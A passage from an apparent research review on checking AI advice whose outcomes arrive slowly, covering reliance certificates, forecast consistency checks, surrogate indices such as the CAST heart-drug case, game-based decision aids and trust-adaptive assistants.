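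The weak effect of confidence does not contradict the puzzle experiment. Each person in the speed-dating experiment saw confidence scores from only one range, so the comparison shows whether people follow a generally confident model more often, not whether they can use varying scores to pick out a model's better predictions, as they could with the puzzles.

A user whose results are years away cannot yet observe how accurate the AI's advice is, except perhaps on other questions that resolve sooner. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether accuracy on those questions carries over to slower ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence. Models that made fewer errors on a general knowledge exam also tended to make better forecasts, but the correlation was only 0.38 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.55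 on another. Ability on questions with known answers therefore carried over only in part, and the forecasts were about events in a few months of 2024.

An adviser's accuracy on short-term questions is likely to overstate its accuracy on long-term ones, because recent news is much more useful for predicting the next month than the next five years, and a distant result depends on more decisions in between. Developers could compare an AI's accuracy on questions that resolve after a week, a month and a year. A steep decline would be a warning about longer periods, while a gentle one would offer some reassurance but not proof. Users may assume that short-term accuracy extends to long-term questions, since Biswas and colleagues found that people applied their estimates of an AI's accuracy on one task to another even when the AI was not equally accurate on both.

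### Asking the question in different ways

Users can also change the question and see whether the recommendation changes. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) turns this into a procedure for choices between two options. The result, called a *reliance certificate*, places the recommendation in one of four categories of *warrant*, the paper's term for how widely the recommendation is supported across situations.

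Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the AI recommends a laptop. The procedure has four tiers of tests:

| Tier | Change to the question | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Wording only | Swap the two options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
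| 2 | Narrower situation | Ask about engineering students or art students | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | Broader or related situation | Ask about all students or high-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes every tier has strong warrant. It fails a tier if it reverses even once, and passing a later tier cannot make up for that. For example, an AI that recommends a laptop over a tablet passes if it names the tablet when asked which device is worse. If it recommends the laptop throughout tiers 0 and 1 but a tablet for art students, the warrant is conditional. The user then knows to ask what the student will study, which they would not have learned from a confidence score.

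Vardi and Sedoc used a language model to write the changed questions, so they first checked that it had made the intended kinds of change. Eighteen people compared 24 changed questions with the originals, and a majority recognised the intended relationship in 23 of them.

The next test used 40 questions that had been assigned to the four categories in advance, either by subject experts or by researchers whose questions other experts then reviewed. For all six models tested, the average certificate rose or stayed level from each intended category to the next, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. Individual certificates were less dependable, matching the intended category for 30% of the questions with the weakest model and 60% with the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, when experts had named a better option and the model earned any warrant, it always recommended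 that option.

Vardi and Sedoc also tested seven models on 100 everyday questions whose answers can't readily be checked. GPT-5.6 Sol earned no warrant on 25, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, earned none on 81. The certificates revealed instability that the models' reported confidence did not. GPT-5.4 mini reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but its answer changed when the researchers repeated the question.

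The researchers collected about 21 human answers to each of the same 100 questions. People agreed with one another more on questions where the models' answers received stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models and a weaker one for Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the idea that the certificate measures something other than a model's quirks, but it doesn't test the answers against outcomes. When asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, people split about 14 to 8, although coal clearly does. Five of the seven models' answers received basic warrant on that question, so they were more stable than human opinion.

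A stable recommendation can also be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything, and suggest testing a model on varied questions before using it. Stability can even count against an adviser. In the earlier two-step example, a good adviser would switch between A and B once it learned how likely the user was to get the next step right, so it would earn only conditional warrant, while one that recommended B to everyone would pass all four tiers.

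An unstable recommendation is also not necessarily harmful. If two options are almost equally good, an AI may reasonably recommend either one, and the user will lose little either way. The certificate does not show whether a recommendation is unstable because the options are nearly tied or because the model cannot assess them. Vardi and Sedoc have not yet tested whether people make better decisions when they see a certificate, which would require cases where the outcome eventually becomes known.

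### Moves and forecasts that contradict each other

When an AI's answers to related questions contradict each other, a user can tell before the outcome is known that at least one is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The forecaster must then put its chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a team has to survive that stage to win the tournament. A lower figure would show that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, but not which one.

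They applied the same idea to chess, where programs play so well that people can seldom judge a single move before the game ends. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest programs, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, assuming both sides play their best moves. Its rating should therefore stay almost the same after a player makes the only legal move, or the move the program itself recommends. In tests on 400,000 positions, the rating shifted by more than 0.05 after 6.3% of forced moves and 19.5% of recommended moves. Shifts of more than 0.5 were very rare, at 0.03% or less, but in one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then put the chance at zero after the move it had recommended.

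More computing reduced failures only gradually, by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when the program examined eight times as many possibilities per position. Chess also suits such checks because its rules determine exactly which positions are equivalent, whereas a doctor would struggle to find two patients whose treatment must be identical.

Probability theory gives similar rules for forecasts. If a forecaster gives a new product a 50% chance of launching, and a 40% chance of making a profit if it launches, the chance that it launches and makes a profit must be 20%. Paleka and colleagues tested language models on ten rules of this kind and compared the violations with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Models that broke the rule in this example more often also made worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions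 from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

The correlation of 0.92 probably overstates how well the best check works. It is the highest of 40 correlations, all from a small group of models, and more capable models may be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can score a forecaster on these now, but nobody can yet know how well such scores predict accuracy over several years.

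Later results on model consistency seem to conflict. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two consistency checks, one of which required that bitcoin be rated no more likely to pass a higher price than a lower one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found frequent contradictions in forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, even though it could search the news. One possible reason is that Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked each related question separately, whereas the earlier checks compared possible outcomes of a single event, which a model may have considered together.

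Yuan and colleagues then tried several ways of removing the contradictions:

| Method | Change in contradictions | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Let a language model without special training reconcile them | −100% | +4.0% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −42% to −53% | −6.6% |
| Train a small model to reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |

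Making forecasts perfectly consistent improved accuracy only a little and sometimes reduced it. If a forecaster gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each, the obvious correction of lowering both to 50% makes the first forecast worse when the event's true chance is 60%. The reasoning behind the forecasts can help identify the mistake, for example if one of them rests on an outdated article. When Yuan and colleagues left the reasoning out of their own method, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

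Their method is less helpful for slow questions than these figures suggest, because they trained the small model on the outcomes of earlier questions, which had resolved within about a year. Developers would have no such training data for a new kind of advice whose results take a decade.

Researchers can test a model's forecasts for every possible contradiction without waiting for outcomes, but forecasts that pass may still be terrible, as Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality*. A forecaster who gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each, for example, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so the forecaster is certain to lose 20 cents. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts avoids every guaranteed loss of this kind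 exactly when it fits some valid assignment of probabilities.

Similar theorems cover choices. In the two-step example, a consistency check would catch an AI that estimates a user's chance of getting the next step right at 50% and still recommends B, because A is worth more at that probability. It would miss an AI that wrongly estimates the chance at 80%, because recommending B is consistent with that estimate.

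## Tests of feedback and support during a series of decisions

After a user acts on advice, some evidence, such as test scores before graduation or scans before recovery or death, arrives even if the final result is years away. Researchers have worked out when this early evidence can replace the final result. They have also tested debriefings, aids that spare the user from judging every recommendation in a series, and assistants that change their behaviour when a user trusts them too much or too little.

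### Early measures of later results

A *surrogate* is a proxy good enough to replace the final result. Prentice's 1989 condition requires that the decision affect the final result only through the early measure. More exactly, among people who started out alike and have the same value on the early measure, final results must not depend on which option they took.

One measure seldom captures everything a decision does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their index is the final result that older records would lead one to expect from a person's early measures. The method needs an experiment that shows how the decision changes the early measures, and older records that link those measures to final results. The older records need not show which option anyone took. In the simplest version,

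estimated effect on the final result = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …,

where each *e* is the decision's effect on one early measure, and each *w* is how much the final result rises in the older records with every extra unit of that measure.

Suppose a school randomly gives some pupils a study plan from an AI. A year later, their maths scores are 4 marks higher than other pupils' and their reading scores are 1 mark lower. In the records of older pupils, each extra maths mark is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra reading mark with a 1 point higher chance. Years before anyone graduates, the school can estimate that the plan raises the chance of graduating by 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1 percentage point.

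The plan may also affect graduation in a way the tests don't measure. If it tires pupils so much that their graduation rate is 3 percentage points lower than predicted from their scores, the true effect is −2 points, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

Even if the scores capture the plan's whole effect, the weights may be wrong. Pupils with supportive parents tend to score well and to graduate, so the records may overstate the effect of a maths mark on graduation. If a mark adds only 0.2 points, the plan's true effect is 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden factors of this kind can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which people use a service more at first but fewer of them stay in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also looks for a way to correct the index for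 such factors.

The older records must also come from people comparable to the current users. In the two-step example, past users with an 80% chance of getting the next step right had 0 after choosing B but averaged 8.4 by the end, while those who chose A had 4 and ended with 7. An index learned from these users correctly favours B by 1.4, although the first payoff alone favours A. If the past users had only an even chance, those who chose B would average 6, and the index would wrongly favour A for a user with an 80% chance.

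Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with an index of people's employment, earnings and welfare payments over the first six quarters, using weights from three other sites. The predicted effect on employment was close to the measured one, and its standard error was 35% smaller. Matching that precision with the nine-year outcomes would have taken about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it excludes chance variation in outcomes after the first six quarters, so a good surrogate index can reduce much of the noise as well as the delay.

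This was a favourable test, because all four sites ran the same kind of programme and early employment is a natural predictor of later employment. With a new kind of advice, nobody can check the surrogate condition until some final results arrive. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of early measures that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies.

### When the early measure improves and more patients die

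The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. It enrolled patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack and tested whether drugs that suppressed these beats would prevent sudden death.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that more patients died. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). If the extra beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have neither helped nor harmed patients. The drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, which the surrogate condition rules out.

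An AI that judged treatments by their effect on extra heartbeats would have recommended these drugs, and each patient's heart monitor readings would have seemed to confirm the advice. Doctors would have been unlikely to discover the error from experience. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs could expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7, a difference nobody would notice without a control group.

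CAST's result can also mislead doctors who apply it to different kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the warning against flecainide to several heart conditions that the trial did not study.

### How often early measures mislead

Online platforms have much more experience with this problem than hospitals do, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most lasting only a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. The size of an effect often shifts, but it is usually hard to find a better predictor of the long-run effect than the early value of the measure the company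 cares about.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared what Netflix would have concluded from 14 days of data with what it found after 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the 14-day data would have led Netflix to miss at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day data showed to be worth launching. High agreement is easier to reach if most changes have no clear effect at either date.

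A surrogate index can also guide action better than a simpler early measure. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose which actions a firm took towards its customers. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. By contrast, choosing actions to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the firm's existing practice.

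The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list raise more concern about advice than the general rule relieves, because several involve quality. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Advice that appeals at once but disappoints later could likewise increase use at first and then reduce it, and Sigerson and colleagues note that people who adjust chatbots may face a similar problem.

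Early measures also become less reliable once someone tries to improve them. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A company could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, without making anyone want to stay. An AI trained to improve an early measure has the same incentive. Athey and colleagues point out that adding more measures makes such manipulation harder. In advertising, for example, clickbait raises clicks but not the time people spend on the seller's website.

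Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking a surrogate measure. Such experiments are scarce and unrepresentative, partly because companies stop obviously harmful changes early. Platforms also have the advantage that their early measures are often nearly the same as their final ones. Someone who takes career advice has no similarly close measure, after two weeks, of whether the career will be satisfying.

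### One rule for a whole game

A good surrogate gives the user earlier evidence about a decision. An AI can instead reduce the number of judgements the user has to make, for example by giving one rule that applies throughout a task. Bastani and colleagues tested such rules in a kitchen game where the player assigns a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. Some workers are much slower at some jobs, so it can be best to leave a worker idle until a suitable job comes up.

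Their program chooses a tip in three steps:

1. It learns the game well enough to calculate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total result of taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing perfectly from then on.
2. It goes through the recorded games of earlier players and, for each possible tip, replaces the player's action wherever the tip applies.
3. It adds up the *Q* values of the resulting actions and picks the tip with the highest sum.

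This method finds the mistakes that add the most steps in total, which may not be the most frequent ones. Suppose players make one mistake 50 times, adding 0.1 steps each time, and another 10 times, adding 2 steps each time. Correcting the rarer mistake saves 20 steps, compared with only 5 for the common one.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that a tip will not lead players into situations they seldom met before. In the two-step example, suppose that a perfect player always gets the next step right and that past users all took A. The program would value B at 10 and A at 7, so it would recommend B even to users with a 50% chance of getting the next step wrong, for whom B is worth only 6. Bastani and colleagues found that the situations players faced did not shift much in their game, but the assumption is less likely to hold when advice leads someone into unfamiliar situations.

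After collecting games from 355 players, the researchers randomly assigned 2,328 new players to four groups. One group got no tip, and another got the program's tip. A third got the tip that experienced players most often recommended, and the last got a tip from a simpler program that looked for the most frequent differences between how people played and the perfect strategy. Some players had all three workers throughout, while others lost the chef after two rounds and played four more without one.

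With a full kitchen, 35% of players who saw the program's tip played the last round perfectly, compared with 24–29% of the other groups. The tip helped more when the chef had left. Players who saw it did as well in their first round without the chef as players with no tip did in their fourth. In the last round, 19% of players who saw the tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

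The winning tip for the short-staffed kitchen was that the server should cook twice, which looked wrong because the server is a slow cook. Experienced players had recommended that the server cook once, a change in the right direction but too small. The simpler program's tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, was part of the perfect strategy but slowed players down, probably because it concerned the end of the game and distracted them from the cooking.

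At first, far fewer players followed the program's tip than the one from experienced players, although the share following it more than doubled over the four rounds. Several wrote that they ignored it at first, then tried it and saw their times improve. Another tried it, did worse, tried again without success and gave it up. A tip leaves the user less to judge, but results still seem to play a large part in whether people accept it. These players had results within minutes and could replay the same kitchen. Someone making a single career decision would have no earlier results to go on, like the players in the first round, when the best tip looked least convincing.

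Players who saw the program's tip also adopted other parts of the perfect strategy that nobody had told them about, such as having the server chop once. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that they combined the tip with their own experience. Some of these changes may follow more directly from the tip, since a server who cooks twice leaves the sous-chef free to plate.

### Ruling out the worst options

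In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a system that removes the options an AI considers worst and lets people choose among the rest. People can't ignore this restriction as they could a tip. In the game used for the test, a wildfire spreads randomly across a grid of 100 squares. The player puts out the fire in one burning square at each step and tries to save as many squares as possible.

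An AI scores every possible move, and the system rescales the scores so that the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may choose any move whose score is within a margin ε of the best. If the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.4 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves two moves and a margin of 0.2 leaves three. With a margin of 0, the AI in effect plays alone, and with a margin of 1 the person has a free choice. (The system also adds a little randomness to the scores, which makes the best margin easier to find.)

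1,600 people played 16,000 games with various margins. At the best margin, around 0.1, their results were 29.65% better than those of people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI's. The gain over the AI is small and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of many margins using the same games. It is still notable because the AI alone did much better than people alone, so letting people make the final choice might have been expected to lower the score.

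Letting people choose can help when they know something the AI does not. Suppose half of all users in the two-step example have an 80% chance of getting the next step right, the other half have a 50% chance, and the AI cannot tell them apart. B is worth 7.2 on average and A is worth 7, so an AI that decides alone gives everyone B. If the system offers both, and users know their own abilities, the skilled ones take B for 8.4 and the others take A for 7, an average of 7.7. But if everyone takes A for its larger first payoff, the average is 7, which is worse than if the AI had decided alone.

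A likely reason for the gain in the wildfire game is that the AI's scores were imperfect. When several moves had nearly equal scores, a person looking at the map may have chosen among them slightly better than the AI did, while the system prevented serious mistakes. The players' private knowledge cannot explain the gain, because the AI could see the whole state of the fire.

The experiment does not show that restricting people works better than advising them, because no group received an ordinary recommendation that it could reject. Restriction also has a drawback when results are slow, because if the AI wrongly excludes the best option, the user cannot choose it and nobody will learn how it would have turned out.

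Both aids also depend on someone having solved the verification problem beforehand. Bastani and colleagues deliberately chose a game whose perfect strategy they could compute. Straitouri and colleagues trained their AI on the game and used thousands of finished games to find the best margin. Where no simulator exists, Bastani and colleagues suggest learning from the records of the best workers, but it is hard to establish who those workers are when the work is slow and uncertain.

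### Feedback the next day

Soldiers and pilots often review a mission after it ends, and these reviews could cover the AI's advice too. In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) gave people this kind of feedback a day late. The 53 participants completed five sessions, each with 30 images in which a soldier might be hiding. For each image, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They rated their trust in the AI at the start and after every ten images.

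The day after each session, all three groups saw a ranking of participants. One group also saw the scores of the AI, the participant and the participant's final decisions. Another also saw six of the images with the right answer and an explanation of the AI's output. The third group saw only the ranking.

Scores and reviewed cases, the two main kinds of feedback, provide different information. A score summarises 30 results, so five sessions provide 150, far more than the 32 clear outcomes that an ideal learner needed in the earlier example. The reviewed cases provide only 30 results in total, but they might show where the AI fails. Fer and colleagues point out that an AI with a 90% success rate may still be wrong about every case of a particular type.

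The researchers then built a statistical model to predict participants' reported trust. It explained about 70% of the variation, mostly from each person's identity and initial trust in the AI. Removing initial trust lowered that figure by 18 percentage points, and removing identity lowered it by 9. Removing the variables for what the scores or reviewed cases had shown slightly improved the predictions. This is weak evidence against these kinds of feedback, because most participants received only one or neither, but it gives no reason to think the details of the feedback mattered much.

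The model also predicts how much people trust the AI, not whether they should. Fer and colleagues leave calibrated trust for later work and do not report whether either kind of feedback led to better decisions. No group got immediate feedback, so the experiment cannot show what effect the one-day delay had. The delay might even have helped. Fer and colleagues cite education research in which delayed feedback improved long-term memory, partly because students had time to forget their wrong answers, but remembering a right answer is a different skill from judging an adviser.

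A debriefing could also replay a decision in a simulator to show what the rejected option would probably have brought, which people never learn from ordinary experience. This might keep them from blaming the wrong adviser, as players may have done in the naval game. But simulated feedback does not always work, as Brehmer and Elg found with their fire-fighting students. The value of a replay also depends on how accurate the simulator is, as it does when developers use simulated outcomes in training.

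### Assistants that respond to the user's trust

An assistant could try to compensate for people's misplaced trust instead of waiting for them to correct it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version. After each problem they saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

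Doctors' trust in the AI on one problem predicted their mistakes on the next. When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis and was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% for those with lower trust. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% for those with higher trust.

The assistant therefore gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The first change reduced under-reliance and the second reduced over-reliance. In a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, people whose trust was low or high at the time made the right final choice 67.8% of the time with the adaptive assistant and 58.4% with an ordinary one, counting only questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed. A forced ten-second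 pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The timing of explanations seemed to matter. Doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case became less accurate, perhaps because they also read many persuasive arguments for wrong answers. However, each group had only 20 or 30 people. An explanation on one problem can also change a person's trust on later ones, so the people who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who did so in another, which weakens the comparisons.

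The method requires a measure of the user's trust in the AI, and in ordinary life people will not rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the course of the session, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Most of their formulas also used the AI's record of right and wrong answers, which is unavailable when outcomes are delayed.

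They acknowledge that prompt feedback on every decision is unavailable in most real settings. The pause and the counter-arguments do not require outcomes, so an assistant could still use them if it occasionally asked people about their trust. But in the experiment, trust rose and fell in response to right answers that people had just seen. Without those answers, high trust might reflect only a fluent style or frequent agreement, and the experiment does not show that the same thresholds would identify when people are about to make a mistake.

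Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a program that indicates when people should trust the AI. It uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the features of a case, receives a reward for that choice, and adjusts its later choices. The program estimates the best answer from the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, then marks each opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate. They tested it on data from three earlier experiments, with no live users.

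Some of the results look too good. On one part of Lu and Yin's speed-dating data, the AI had been right 70% of the time and people with its help 64%, but the best version of the program was right 94% of the time, which is implausibly high for predicting second dates. Lu and Yin had shown the same small set of cases to many participants, so a program that learned the right answer after each prediction could probably reuse it when the case came up again. Reusing answers would not help with a new case, or with an old one whose result was not yet known.

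Performance also depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. On a set of diagnoses by bowel specialists, one version of the program did much better than the doctors with AI help, while another did worse than the doctors alone. Choosing between the versions requires known results, as does any later learning by the program. Henrique and Santos state that their method assumes immediate and accurate feedback on every decision. For slower decisions, they suggest using intermediate signals. But if a signal improves while the final result gets worse, as happened with the heartbeats in CAST, the program would learn to mark bad advice as trustworthy.
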